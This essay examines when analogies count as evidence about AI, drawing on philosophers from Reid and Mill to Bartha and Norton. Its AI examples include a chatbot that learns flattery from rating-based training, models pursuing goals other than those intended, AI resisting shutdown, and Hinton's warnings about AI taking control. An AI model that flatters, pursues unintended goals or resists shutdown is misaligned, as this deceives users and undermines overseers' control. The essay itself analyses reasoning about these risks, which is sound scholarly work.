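# When analogies are evidence about AI

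## What an argument by analogy is and what analogies do in debates about AI

An analogy is a comparison that picks out ways in which two things, or two systems of things, are alike. In an argument by analogy, someone uses those similarities as a reason to think that the two share a further feature. Judges reason this way from old cases to new ones, and pharmacologists from mice to people.

In debates about artificial intelligence, people constantly compare AI with human evolution, nuclear weapons, corporations, earlier waves of automation and children, partly because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet and nobody can study them directly. Someone who thinks of AI as a child expects a different future from someone who thinks of it as a weapon, yet both can list real similarities. So it matters whether, and when, such similarities are evidence of anything.

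### The form of the argument

The better-known case in the comparison is the source, and the less-known case is the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form of the argument in three steps, roughly these:

1. The source and the target are alike in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. So the target has that feature too, or one much like it.

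The further feature is called the projected feature because the arguer projects it from the source onto the target. For example, someone might argue that children learn from the people around them and mostly come to share their values, so a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will come to share human values too, because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing. Here the child is the source, the language model is the target, learning from people is the known likeness, and shared values are the projected feature.

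The conclusion does not follow with certainty, and the form alone doesn't help in telling good arguments from bad ones. The philosopher of science John Norton gives two examples from astronomy in *The Material Theory of Induction*. Galileo saw shadows on the Moon that had the shape and motion of mountain shadows on Earth, and he correctly inferred that the Moon has mountains. The Moon also has depressions that look like Earth's seas, but the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that they contain water. Both arguments fit the three steps equally well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has produced an acceptable rule for analogy that holds whatever the subject matter, as the rules of deductive logic do.

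### Hesse's table and life on other planets

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that it was "not unreasonable to think" that living creatures of various kinds might inhabit the other planets, because those planets resemble the Earth. Like the Earth, they circle the sun and get their light from it. Several turn on an axis, so they must have day and night. Some have moons, and all obey the same law of gravitation.

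In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse introduced a way of laying out such arguments with one column for each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts Reid's argument into her format, with Mars representing the planets. The version below adds one difference that Reid acknowledged, distance from the sun.

| Earth (source) | Mars (target) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun | positive analogy |
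| turns on its axis | turns on its axis | positive analogy |
| subject to gravity | subject to gravity | positive analogy |
| has a moon | has moons | positive analogy |
| nearer the sun | about one and a half times as far away | negative analogy |
| supports life | may support life | projected feature |

The labels "positive" and "negative" come from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who also wrote a book on probability. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. A third set, the neutral analogy, contains the features of the source that nobody has yet found or ruled out in the target. The projected feature always starts in this third set. The moons of Mars were also in it when Reid wrote. Astronomers knew of moons around Jupiter and Saturn, but Asaph Hall did not find the two around Mars until 1877.

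Hesse called the relations across her table horizontal and the relations down a column vertical. Horizontal relations are likenesses and differences between the cases, while vertical relations are connections within a single case, usually causes and effects. Reid's table is fairly impressive when read only across, but less so when read down the Earth column, because then each row has to have something to do with life. Sunlight plainly does, and gravity helps to hold an atmosphere in place, but it is much less clear what a moon contributes. The table also has no row for liquid water or the composition of the air, which Reid could have known almost nothing about on other planets.

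Hesse's simplest example, which the philosopher Paul Bartha (2015) reproduces in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, is about whether there are humans on the Moon. The Earth has humans, and both it and the Moon are spherical, but only the Earth has an atmosphere. This difference matters more than the similarity because humans need air to survive, whereas a spherical shape does nothing to keep them alive.

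Hesse remarked, in a passage that Norton quotes, that the argument would be stronger for Venus, since Venus is more like the Earth. Venus was an unlucky example because, although it is nearly the Earth's size and has a thick atmosphere, its surface is hot enough to melt lead. But Hesse added in the same passage that the strength of the argument also depends on whether the likenesses are causally related to the presence of humans.

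The same check applies to the analogy between a child and a language model. If children acquire values simply by being exposed to a great deal of human behavior, the argument has some support, because a language model is also exposed to a great deal of it in written form. If children also need an inborn attachment to their parents and a wish for approval, reading may not be enough, however much the model reads. Deciding between these explanations requires finding out how children acquire values, and adding more similarities to the table won't settle it.

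### Four uses of analogy

The analogies so far have all been arguments for a conclusion. People also use analogies to illustrate an idea, suggest a hypothesis, or prove that something is possible. Much of the trouble in AI debates arises when a speaker uses an analogy for one purpose and the audience takes it for another.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, gave a clear example of an analogy used as an illustration. In an interview reported in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he said that the best way to understand the situation "emotionally" is to picture someone with a very cute tiger cub. Unless you can be very sure it won't want to kill you when it has grown up, he said, you should worry. The word "emotionally" shows that he meant the cub to make an abstract worry vivid. The headline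 of Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* kept the cub and the warning but left out "emotionally", so the analogy reads like a forecast that AI will turn on people as a grown cub turns on its owner.

Hinton's follow-up sentence invites the headline's reading. But the comparison is a very weak basis for a forecast. Grown tigers are dangerous because they are large predators with predatory instincts. The similarities given are that AI is appealing now and will be more powerful later, and neither is the reason tigers kill.

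An analogy can also suggest a hypothesis. The standard AI example involves gradient descent and misalignment. A neural network is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, and gradient descent is the usual method of setting them. The developers choose an objective, run the network on examples, and measure its error. An algorithm then works out which direction to change each value to reduce the error, and adjusts all the values slightly. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Because nobody writes the resulting behavior by hand, a network can score well in training without having learned quite what its developers intended. If they reward a chatbot for answers that people rate highly, it may learn to flatter. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers intended.

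Some AI researchers came to take misalignment seriously partly because of a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favored the spread of genes, yet it produced people who use contraception. A researcher can use this comparison to decide what to look for in trained networks, such as goals that differ from the training objective. Concluding from it that gradient descent will probably produce such goals requires a much stronger claim.

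An existence proof uses one real case to show that something can happen. Hinton used one in August 2025, when he said that a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). A single case refutes the claim that such control is impossible, however much an AI system differs from a mother in other ways.

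But Hinton also used the example to propose that companies build maternal instincts into their AI systems, and he predicted that most of these "super-intelligent caring AI mothers" would not want to get rid of the instinct. One case of control is not enough to support the proposal or the prediction, because it does not show what makes mothers respond to babies or whether engineers can produce the same thing in a machine. The control is also rather limited, since a crying baby gets fed but does not decide where the family lives. If this is the only example, that is some reason to think such control is rare.

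The most demanding use of an analogy is prediction. Someone might argue that AI will hold down wages for decades because British wages stagnated for roughly the first fifty years of the Industrial Revolution. This argument claims that wages will stagnate and roughly how long that will last, which is a stronger claim than saying that they could stagnate or that economists should look into it.

Analogies can sometimes support claims as strong as this. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by running water through a system of pipes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this works because the equations for twisting and for ideal fluid flow share a mathematical form. Within the limits of the idealization, a measurement in the water gives the corresponding value in the structure. Nobody has such equations connecting power looms to language models.

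Either the audience or the speaker can confuse these uses. A critic can needlessly list the differences between tigers and computers when the speaker only wanted a memorable illustration. A speaker can also rely on an analogy to support a prediction and then, when someone objects, say it was only an illustration.

### Two meanings of "plausible"

Later philosophers have disagreed about how good Reid's argument was. Susan Stebbing found it "not unplausible" because Reid concluded so little. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about the other planets and about which of their properties might matter. They may have been judging slightly different things, since "plausible" has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

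Calling a claim plausible can mean giving it a probability, the degree of belief a reasonable person would hold on the evidence. That probability can be high or low, and it can change with further evidence. Reid seems to have meant something like this, since he said his conclusion had some probability.

In the other sense, a plausible claim is one that deserves investigation, which is more than being merely possible. Philosophers call this prima facie plausibility, and it has no numerical value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, a mathematician might conjecture that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The analogy is a reason to look for a proof, but it would be odd to conclude from it that the conjecture is 80% likely.

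A claim's probability doesn't determine whether it is worth investigating. A small chance of a catastrophe may well deserve a research program, while a claim that is more likely than not may be too trivial to investigate. So when somebody calls it plausible that AI systems will resist being switched off, a listener who takes "plausible" to mean "probable" will understand something quite different from one who takes it to mean "worth checking".

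Fortune quotes Hinton as saying in an interview that the probability of AI taking control is very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%. That range is too wide to convey much more than that the danger is worth taking seriously. He then gave a real estimate of 10% to 20%, which he called a "wild guess". His tiger cub analogy doesn't give a basis for that estimate or any other.

### Five views of what gives an analogy weight

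Philosophers and people who argue about AI have given at least five accounts of when a comparison supports its conclusion. Mill's is the most permissive: every likeness between two cases adds some probability to the conclusion, unless we know the likeness is irrelevant. Hesse held that likenesses count only if they are causally connected to the feature we are inferring, and if no essential difference between the cases blocks the inference. On a view that goes back to Aristotle's account of arguing from examples, a general principle covering both cases supports the conclusion, and the comparison is a way of arriving at that principle. Forecasters often prefer to collect many past cases, none of them especially close, and count how often each outcome occurred. Finally, some critics say that people should not use analogies as arguments about AI at all, and should argue instead from detailed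 claims about AI systems themselves.

These views differ partly on the facts about particular comparisons, such as whether natural selection and gradient descent work similarly enough for one to be evidence about the other. They also differ on how to weigh a comparison once the facts are known, and in particular on whether a single difference can invalidate it. Finally, they differ on how well people reason with analogies. Even a sound method of arguing by analogy may work badly in practice if most people can't tell a relevant similarity from a superficial one, or if a metaphor changes our opinions without giving us any reason to change them. Scientists and judges have relied on analogies for centuries, and their record gives some idea of how often the method works. We can also ask whether people who compare AI with evolution or nuclear weapons have changed their comparisons as they learned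 more about AI.

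## The view that every similarity adds some probability

In a treatise on logic in 1843, Mill set out a permissive view of analogy, in which every similarity counts unless we know it is irrelevant. Many people who haven't read him argue this way. Someone might say that a neural network is like a brain because both consist of many simple connected units, both learn from examples, and both store what they learn in the strength of the connections. The speaker seems to expect each similarity to make the conclusion a little more likely.

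### Mill's competition between likenesses and differences

We are often sure that a feature of the source depends on some other property of it, without knowing which one. Mill thought that any property the target shares might be the one that matters, or might have the same underlying cause as the feature. Suppose a botanist knows ten properties of a poisonous plant. Exactly one of them goes with the poison, but the botanist has no idea which. A new plant with nine of the ten properties then has a nine in ten chance of being poisonous. Mill gave the same figure in a general rule, that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the probability that they agree in a further one is 0.9. Differences count against the analogy, in what he called a "competition" with the points of agreement.

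The probability in the plant example is 0.9 only if the poison depends on exactly one of the ten properties. If it requires two of them together, the chance that the new plant has both is 0.8. If it requires five, the chance is 0.5. So a long list of similarities is much weaker evidence when the feature depends on many conditions at once, as life on a planet does and human values probably do.

Mill put limits on his own rule. He would infer a new species' unobserved properties from those of a similar species, because botanists and zoologists know a great deal about plants and animals. He thought too little was known about the other planets for the same method to work on them. He also noted that the Moon seems to lack air and water, which living things on Earth need. He reasoned that any life on the Moon must therefore depend on quite different causes, so the Moon's other similarities to the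 Earth are evidence against life there. This is a good argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that every similarity adds some probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a more recent example of a similarity that weakens an analogy. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than ancient Mars was, because ancient Mars was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the analogy gives better support for life on ancient Mars, the less similar of the two.

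### Harrod's urn, and how to fill it

The economist Roy Harrod gave Mill's rule a mathematical basis in 1956. He treated the known properties of the source as a random sample of all its properties, like balls drawn from an urn. A red ball stands for a property the target shares, and a white ball for one it lacks. If nine of the first ten balls are red, most of the balls in the urn are probably red, so the next one probably is too. Ten draws from an urn that was only half red would produce nine or more red balls about 1% of the time.

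This is sound reasoning about urns. To apply it to an analogy, we have to decide what counts as one ball, and nobody knows how. The table for Reid's argument about Mars had four similarities and one difference, which gives life on Mars a probability of 0.8. But a planet that orbits the sun is subject to gravity, so someone could reasonably merge those two rows and get three out of four, or 0.75. Someone else could replace the one difference, distance from the sun, with four: Mars is farther away, gets dimmer sunlight, is colder, and has a longer year. That gives four out of eight, or 0.5. All three lists accurately describe the same two planets.

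Harrod also has to assume that the sample of properties is random. In practice, the person making the argument chooses them, and an advocate of an analogy will mention likenesses while a critic mentions differences. Honest observers can end up with a biased sample too, because some properties are easier to notice than others. Users notice a chatbot's writing most, and its developers trained it on human writing, so a list of what users notice will make it look more like a person than a complete list would.

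Even if we could solve both problems, some similarities should still count for nothing. In 1964 the philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out an analogy between the relation "has the same color as" among swans and the relation "is congruent with", meaning "has the same length as", among line segments. The two relations share three formal properties. Every swan has the same color as itself. If one swan has the same color as a second, the second has the same color as the first. And if the first matches the second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third. The same is true of line segments and length. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that line segments of the same length do.

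Mill could answer that he excluded resemblances we know to be irrelevant, and everyone knows that these three formal properties have nothing to do with flocking. But we know that from our knowledge of swans and geometry, which no amount of counting would have provided. In a debate about AI, the two sides usually disagree about which resemblances are relevant, and each side's list includes items that the other would exclude.

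### Keynes's limited variety

Keynes looked for a general fact about the world that would justify inferring new similarities from known ones. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he suggested that the countless properties of an object all arise from a limited number of underlying ones, which he called generator properties. To use an example that isn't his, suppose a virus gives a patient a fever, a rash and a cough. If a second patient has the fever and the rash, there is some chance that the same virus caused them, and therefore some chance that this patient has the cough too.

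Keynes called his assumption the limitation of independent variety. If properties fall into a finite number of groups, two properties chosen for study have a nonzero chance of belonging to the same group, and further evidence can raise that chance. If the number of groups were infinite, the chance might be zero, and then no amount of evidence could raise it.

One difficulty, which Keynes discussed at length, is that different generators can produce the same property. A different virus could cause the same fever and rash without the cough. He thought this was the only real source of doubt when we infer by analogy that other people are conscious. Each of us knows from experience that our own conscious states cause some of our actions, and we see other people act in similar ways. We could be wrong about them only if something else could cause such actions. Few of us take that possibility seriously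 with other people, but it is a serious one with a chatbot that describes its feelings, because training on human writing could produce the same sentences whether or not the chatbot feels anything.

Keynes did not think his assumption was self-evident. He needed only a starting probability above zero that it was true, which experience could then increase, and he thought experience had increased it. But he said he had no "conclusive or perfectly satisfactory" answer to what entitles us to that starting probability.

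Hesse found a more damaging problem in the mathematics. Keynes could show that similarities raise the probability of the conclusion when there are no known differences between the cases, but when there is a real difference, the probability does not change. This rules out practically every analogy anyone would want to use. Keynes remarked that a perfect analogy would have little practical use, because a new case that matched the old ones in every way would be identical to one of them.

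### Carnap's bins

The same problem arose again in the work of Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who tried to build a logic of induction as exact as deductive logic. We can picture his system as sorting objects into bins, one for each possible combination of properties. Two properties, such as silvery and hard, give four bins: silvery and hard, silvery and soft, and so on. Each bin starts with the same count, and every object we observe adds one to its bin's count.

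If each bin starts with a count of one, finding a metal that is silvery and hard raises that bin's count to two. We then see that a second metal is silvery. It must belong either in the silvery-and-hard bin, with a count of two, or in the silvery-and-soft bin, with a count of one. The first metal has therefore raised the probability that the second is hard from 1/2 to 2/3.

Now suppose we also know that the first metal rusts and the second doesn't. With three properties there are eight bins, and the first metal is in a bin for things that rust, where the second cannot be. The two bins still open to the second metal have equal counts, so the probability that it is hard falls back to exactly 1/2, as though we had never seen the first metal.

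Hesse proved in *Analogy and Confirmation Theory* (1964) that in Carnap's original system, whatever count the bins start with, a single known difference removes all the support that the similarities had added. She used Achinstein's example of rhodium, a metal very similar to platinum. If chemists discover a new property in platinum, they have some reason to expect it in rhodium. In Carnap's system they have no reason to expect it, just as they would have none if they had discovered the property in oxygen.

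One could try to avoid this problem by leaving out the differences that don't matter. Hesse replied that the same problem then comes up again, because we learned which differences don't matter from earlier cases, and those cases also differed in ways that somebody had to ignore. No two real things are known to be alike in every respect, so anyone who applies Carnap's system to the world has to start by discarding part of the evidence, and the system provides no way to decide which part.

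Carnap later proposed to repair this by combining the count for whole bins with a second count that tracks each property separately. A number between 0 and 1 sets the weight of each count. Hesse showed that, in a simple case, the mixture behaves as a theory of analogy should. The table below applies her formulas with one choice of settings. We know two properties of the target and want the probability that it has a third. That probability starts at 0.50. Carnap's λ, which sets how slowly the system learns, is 2, and the two counts have equal weight.

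| What we know about the source | Original system | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| shares both known properties and has the feature | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| shares one, differs in the other, and has the feature | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| differs in both and has the feature | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| differs in both and lacks the feature | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The right-hand column is in a sensible order, and a difference now weakens an analogy without making it worthless. But other settings would give other numbers, and logic doesn't determine which settings to use. The third row is also rather worrying, because a source that is unlike the target in both known respects still raises the probability to 0.57. The formula treats all properties alike, whatever they are, so swans would again count as evidence about line segments.

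According to Bartha, Hesse herself had decided by 1975 that it was "not profitable, at least at present" to develop Carnap's repair any further. She proposed a Clustering Postulate instead. According to the postulate, for a group of things of one kind, it is more probable that all of them have a given feature, or that none of them do, than that any other proportion do. Someone who accepts this and has seen many white swans can reasonably expect the next one to be white.

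But Hesse found that the postulate does not justify analogies. It gives little help with them because it applies to things of one kind, and people who argue about comparing a language model to a child disagree about whether the two are the same kind of thing in the way that matters. The postulate is also purely formal, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, it cannot separate good analogies from worthless ones.

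Several philosophers have carried on Carnap's work, among them Ilkka Niiniluoto, Theo Kuipers and Jan-Willem Romeijn. Their formulas include parameters for how similar two things are, and someone has to supply the values. Romeijn says it may be too ambitious to look for the one rational way of assigning probabilities to analogies. He instead offers a collection of statistical models to choose from case by case. That seems right, but it means we have to make the important judgment, which model to use, before we calculate any probabilities.

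### Old evidence

Bayesians represent a person's beliefs as probabilities. The person starts with a prior probability for a hypothesis and, after learning something new, replaces it with the probability of the hypothesis given that information. This is now the most common formal account of evidence, and analogies fit into it badly.

However, an analogy often contains no new information. Biologists knew that natural selection had produced people who use contraception long before anyone compared selection with gradient descent. That fact was already part of the background knowledge they used to judge every hypothesis about AI, so under the Bayesian rule the comparison cannot raise the probability of misalignment. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. New hypotheses raise a further difficulty, because the rule requires a prior probability and nobody may have assigned one yet.

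Adding a rule that lets people raise a probability whenever they notice a good analogy would not be safe. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that anyone who follows a fixed rule for becoming more confident without new evidence is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the person considers fair one by one but that together are certain to lose money.

The usual reply is that analogies help set the prior, before the rule applies. Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, suggested that they are one of the main ways of showing that a new hypothesis deserves a prior high enough for later evidence to matter. Some Bayesians also let people revise an existing prior when they hear a good plausibility argument, with no rule for how far to move it. Archaeologists often do something like this when they reinterpret old finds. People who revise a prior this way follow no rule, so van Fraassen's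 bets can't be used to exploit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the drawback as "a dark corner of the tent", where people reason without any clear rules. Experiments on the source, by contrast, can produce new results, and the history of science has some disputed examples of this.

If analogies affect priors, they matter most when there is little direct evidence. Suppose one researcher gives a hypothesis about future AI systems a prior of 0.05, and another, impressed by an analogy, gives it 0.30. Both then see a test result that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true. They end up at about 0.14 and 0.56, so they still disagree. If the result is instead a thousand times as likely, both end up above 0.98, and the analogy hardly matters. For AI systems that nobody has built yet, the direct evidence is mostly weak, as in the first case.

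### A model with one source and then two

A small model shows what an analogy contributes to such a prior. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers in it are invented. Let *m* be the probability that the target shares the mechanism that produced the feature in the source. Let *b* be the probability that the target has the feature if it does not share the mechanism. Assume also that the mechanism always produces the feature. Once we know that the source has the feature, the probability that the target has it is

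*m* + (1 − *m*)*b*.

Suppose the feature is having goals that the training process was not meant to produce, and the source is human evolution. With *b* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.3, the probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.44. If the mechanism produces the feature only 80% of the time, the probability is 0.38.

Mill's likenesses enter the model through *m*. A newly noticed likeness between evolution and AI training changes the result only if it makes a shared mechanism more probable. Likenesses that don't do this add nothing, however many there are. Hesse's requirement of a causal connection is much the same. The model also shows why analogies are worth arguing about even when they contain no new facts. Everyone accepts that people use contraception, for example, but they can still disagree strongly about *m*.

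Now a critic brings up children as a rival source. Children mostly come to share the values of the people around them, so they lack the feature. Mill knew of such conflicts and mentioned a painting of unknown origin that resembles one master's work in some ways and another's in others.

Suppose the AI system shares the mechanism from evolution, the one from childhood, or neither. It cannot share both, because they lead to opposite results. If each mechanism has a 0.3 probability of being shared, the probability of neither is 0.4. The system has the feature if it shares the evolution mechanism, lacks it if it shares the childhood one, and has it with probability 0.2 if it shares neither. The probability that it has the feature is therefore 0.3 + 0 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.38.

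Although the two analogies are equally good, they don't cancel to leave the 0.2 that we would have had without either. Starting from 0.2, the evolution analogy can raise the probability much further than the childhood analogy can lower it. In this model the two cancel only if the ratio of the evolution analogy's weight to the childhood analogy's is *b* to 1 − *b*, so here the childhood analogy would need four times the weight of the evolution analogy. Equal weights would cancel if *b* were 0.5.

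Changing the weights changes the result much more. If evolution gets a weight of 0.5 and childhood 0.1, the result is 0.58. Swapping the weights gives 0.18. So two people can accept both analogies, agree about *b*, and still get very different results. To resolve the disagreement, they need to find out whether AI training works more like natural selection or more like a childhood.

### Several analogies that share an assumption

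Logic textbooks often say that an argument is stronger if several analogies support its conclusion. Besides evolution, someone worried about misalignment might cite salespeople who chase their bonuses at the customers' expense and students who cram for the exam without learning the subject. If each of the three analogies has a weight of 0.3 and they are independent, the probability that at least one of the mechanisms carries over to AI is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. The probability of the feature is then about 0.73, compared with 0.44 for evolution alone.

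But the three are probably not independent. They all seem to rest on the assumption that when something is selected or rewarded for a measurable result, it tends to pursue something other than what was wanted. Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that this is true of AI training. If it is true, each mechanism carries over with probability 0.75, and if it is false, none of them does. Each analogy still has a weight of 0.3 and on its own still gives 0.44, but two together give 0.50 and three give 0.515. Further examples that rest on the same assumption can't raise the total above 0.52, because none of them carries over if the assumption is false.

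Keynes similarly argued that repeated observations strengthen a generalization mainly by differing from one another, which leaves them with fewer incidental features in common. One new instance that lacks a large feature the others share can add more support than many that have it. For the person with three analogies, a fourth of the same kind would add less than 0.005 to the probability. Evidence from AI systems that raised the probability of the shared assumption from 0.4 to 0.8 would raise the limit from 0.52 to 0.84.

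## The view that only a shared cause or connection carries weight

In the model with evolution and childhood, a similarity mattered only if it made a shared mechanism more likely. Hesse built her 1966 account of scientific analogy around a similar idea. Later philosophers mostly kept the idea, but they disagree about how to state it and about how anyone can tell that two cases share a mechanism without knowing so much about the target that the comparison becomes pointless.

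### Hesse's three conditions

Hesse set three conditions for an acceptable argument by analogy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an objection to each:

1. The source and the target share some observable similarities.
2. In the source, those similarities have a causal connection to the projected feature, and there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.
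3. Nobody has shown that the target lacks an essential property or causal relation of the source.

Hesse called similarities observable if people could notice them before they had a theory, such as the similarity between an echo and a reflection. She distrusted analogies that consist only of a shared equation. The same equation describes an elliptical membrane and the balancing of an acrobat, but she thought this was useless for prediction because no part of the membrane resembles any part of the acrobat. Requiring observable similarities is too strict. Mathematicians argue by analogy about things nobody can observe, and Norton objects that the requirement counts against the fruitful analogy between gravity and electrical attraction, which follow the same law. The requirement is also a poor guide to AI, because the most observable thing about a chatbot is that it writes like a person, and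 people can't see the training that produced the writing.

The causal condition is closer to being right, but people sometimes have a good analogy before they know any causes. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the electricity in his laboratory, including its color, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Pointed metal attracts electricity in the laboratory, so he thought it would probably attract lightning too. He knew only that this thirteenth property went together with the other twelve in the laboratory, and he knew of no cause linking them. He concluded, "Let the experiment be made." Experimenters near Paris made it in 1752 and drew sparks from a tall iron rod during a thunderstorm.

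Knowing a cause in the source isn't always enough either. Fish have gills largely because they live underwater. Whales live underwater too, but they breathe air because their ancestors were land mammals with lungs. The connection between living underwater and having gills doesn't hold for them.

As for the third condition, Hesse suggested that a property is essential if it has a close causal relation to the known similarities. One of her examples was the analogy between heat and a fluid, which physicists had used to work out how heat spreads. Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, since an engine turns some of it into work. But that difference doesn't matter for a wall, which does no work, and engineers still calculate the heat escaping through one as if heat were a conserved fluid. The encyclopedia similarly objects that Hesse judged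 whether a difference was essential without considering what the analogy was for.

In *A causal approach to analogy*, Pietsch starts from the idea that a prediction by analogy holds if the differences between the two cases are causally irrelevant, and he concedes that irrelevance depends on context. For example, the position of the stars at someone's birth normally has no effect on their life, but it may if they are superstitious and an astrologer has frightened them.

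### Bartha's test

Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, defends a test he calls the articulation model, which deals with these problems by starting from the particular argument. He presents it as a conversation between an advocate of the analogy and a polite critic.

The advocate first states how the known similarities are connected to the projected feature in the source. The connection can be a cause, a proof, an explanation or a strong correlation, so Franklin's argument qualifies. The advocate then lists the critical factors, meaning the features of the source that this connection relies on, and says what corresponds to each in the target. The argument passes if the two of them know that the target has at least one of these counterparts and don't know of any that it lacks. Its conclusion is then prima facie plausible. Similarities and differences that aren't on the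 list have no effect on the result.

One of Bartha's examples is an analogy from squares to a conjecture about cubes. Among rectangles with a perimeter of 40, a 15 by 5 rectangle has an area of 75, a 12 by 8 rectangle has an area of 96, and a 10 by 10 square has the largest possible area, 100.

The connection in the source is a proof. If the sides are *x* and *y*, the fixed perimeter means that *x* + *y* equals some constant *c*, so the area is *x*(*c* − *x*). The rate at which the area changes as *x* grows is *c* − 2*x*, which is zero when *x* = *c*/2. Then *y* is also *c*/2, so the rectangle is a square.

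This proof relies on a formula for area, a formula for perimeter, the assumption that the perimeter is fixed, and a theorem about where a function reaches its maximum. Each of these critical factors has a counterpart for a box with sides *x*, *y* and *z*. The volume is *xyz*, the surface area is 2(*xy* + *yz* + *zx*) and can be held fixed, and a similar theorem covers functions of two variables. The conjecture about cubes is therefore worth trying to prove. Boxes have three dimensions instead of two, which is a basic geometric difference, but no step of the proof is known to fail because of it.

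The conjecture is true. The three faces that meet at a corner have areas *xy*, *yz* and *zx*. If the surface area is fixed, the sum of these areas is fixed too, and their product is the square of the volume. Positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the volume is largest when the three areas are equal, which makes the box a cube.

Deciding what corresponds to what takes judgment. In his 2020 paper Bartha fixes the perimeter of the box, presumably the total length of its edges, whereas the encyclopedia fixes the surface area. The cube has the largest volume either way, so the choice doesn't matter here, but in an analogy about AI a similar choice can decide the argument. Someone who compares training a language model to raising a child has to say whether training corresponds to childhood alone or to childhood plus the evolution that gave children their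 instincts.

An analogy can pass the test and still lead to a false conclusion. You can cut any polygon into pieces that fit together to make a square of the same area. By analogy, it should be possible to cut any solid with flat faces into pieces that make a cube of the same volume, and for a long time nobody knew of anything to prevent it. In 1900 the mathematician Max Dehn proved that it can't be done with a regular tetrahedron, a pyramid whose four faces are equilateral triangles.

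The test is also easier to pass the less we know. Reid knew the planets had sunlight but knew almost nothing about the other things life needs, so his argument passes. The same argument about the surface of Mars would do much worse today, because we know the surface is very cold and dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges a worry that the model is too permissive. Such permissiveness is tolerable if we conclude only that someone should look for life on Mars.

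Bartha's justification of the test supports about that much. If we had once known as little about the source as we now know about the target, it would have been a mistake to dismiss the projected feature then, since the source turned out to have it. The target is now in the same position, so dismissing the feature there would be inconsistent. This is a good reason to keep an open mind, but we can't learn from it how likely the target is to have the feature.

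### Norton's alternative

Norton considers Bartha's account the best-developed one he has found in the philosophical literature, but thinks it goes in the wrong direction. He argues that whenever philosophers add conditions to a general scheme for analogies, some cases don't fit, and people eventually have to fall back on intuition. To apply Hesse's causal condition, for example, they need to know what counts as a cause, and Hesse herself listed several competing theories of that. Norton concludes that no general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones. In his view, an analogy is justified by a particular fact that covers both cases, and is judged by investigating that fact.

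Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon illustrates this view. Through his telescope, he watched the line between the Moon's bright and dark parts advance as the sun rose there. Points of light appeared in the dark part ahead of the line, then grew and joined it. On Earth, the sun likewise lights the mountain tops while the plains are still dark. In both cases, the dark areas are shadows formed by straight rays of sunlight.

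Given that fact, a peak's height follows from geometry. A point that is lit ahead of the line must stick up from the surface, and the farther ahead it is, the higher it must be. If the Moon has radius *R* and a peak first lights up at a distance *d* from the line, its height *h* satisfies (*R* + *h*)² = *R*² + *d*². Galileo saw some peaks light up about a twentieth of the Moon's diameter away. With a radius of 1,000 miles, *d* is 100 miles and *h* is just under 5 miles, which Galileo rounded down to 4.

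Norton points out that the Earth hardly matters to this argument. Galileo could equally have thought of a head turning toward a lantern, where the light reaches the tip of the nose before the rest of the face. The risky step was deciding that the dark patches were shadows. Galileo himself suspected that some dense substance surrounded the Moon, and he had to assume that it didn't bend the light enough to produce bright spots where there were no mountains.

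Sometimes scientists can test the covering fact by measurement. In the 1930s physicists modeled the nucleus of an atom as a drop of liquid, held together by something like surface tension. In a treatise on nuclear physics, John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed similarities and differences between a nucleus and a drop, but they did not weigh one list against the other. They compared the model's predictions with experiments. The model did badly on the energy levels of nuclei and well on the point at which a nucleus becomes unstable and splits. A single score for overall similarity would have hidden this difference.

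Bartha agrees that this account fits Galileo's case, but he objects that it works only if we can identify the covering fact and have some evidence for it besides the analogy. Often the covering fact is what we are trying to find. For example, the rule about products of numbers with a fixed sum covers both rectangles and boxes, but someone who already knew how to apply it to boxes would not need the analogy.

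Bartha also gives an example from physics. In the nineteenth century, physicists knew that hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, much as a tuning fork or a string produces only certain notes, so some of them looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. The idea failed, but many people at the time found it plausible. Nobody had independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, so according to Bartha, Norton has to say that nothing justified the search. Bartha concedes that Norton is writing only about empirical science, which makes the physics example a fairer test of Norton's view than the rectangles.

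The two accounts seem to me to conflict less than this suggests, if only because they set different standards.

Bartha tests whether a hypothesis deserves investigation, while Norton asks what justifies believing it. Most analogies about future AI are closer to the tuning fork example than to the Moon example. If we knew a law that covered both human institutions and AI systems, we could apply it to AI directly, but the dispute is usually over whether such a law exists.

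### The extrapolator's circle

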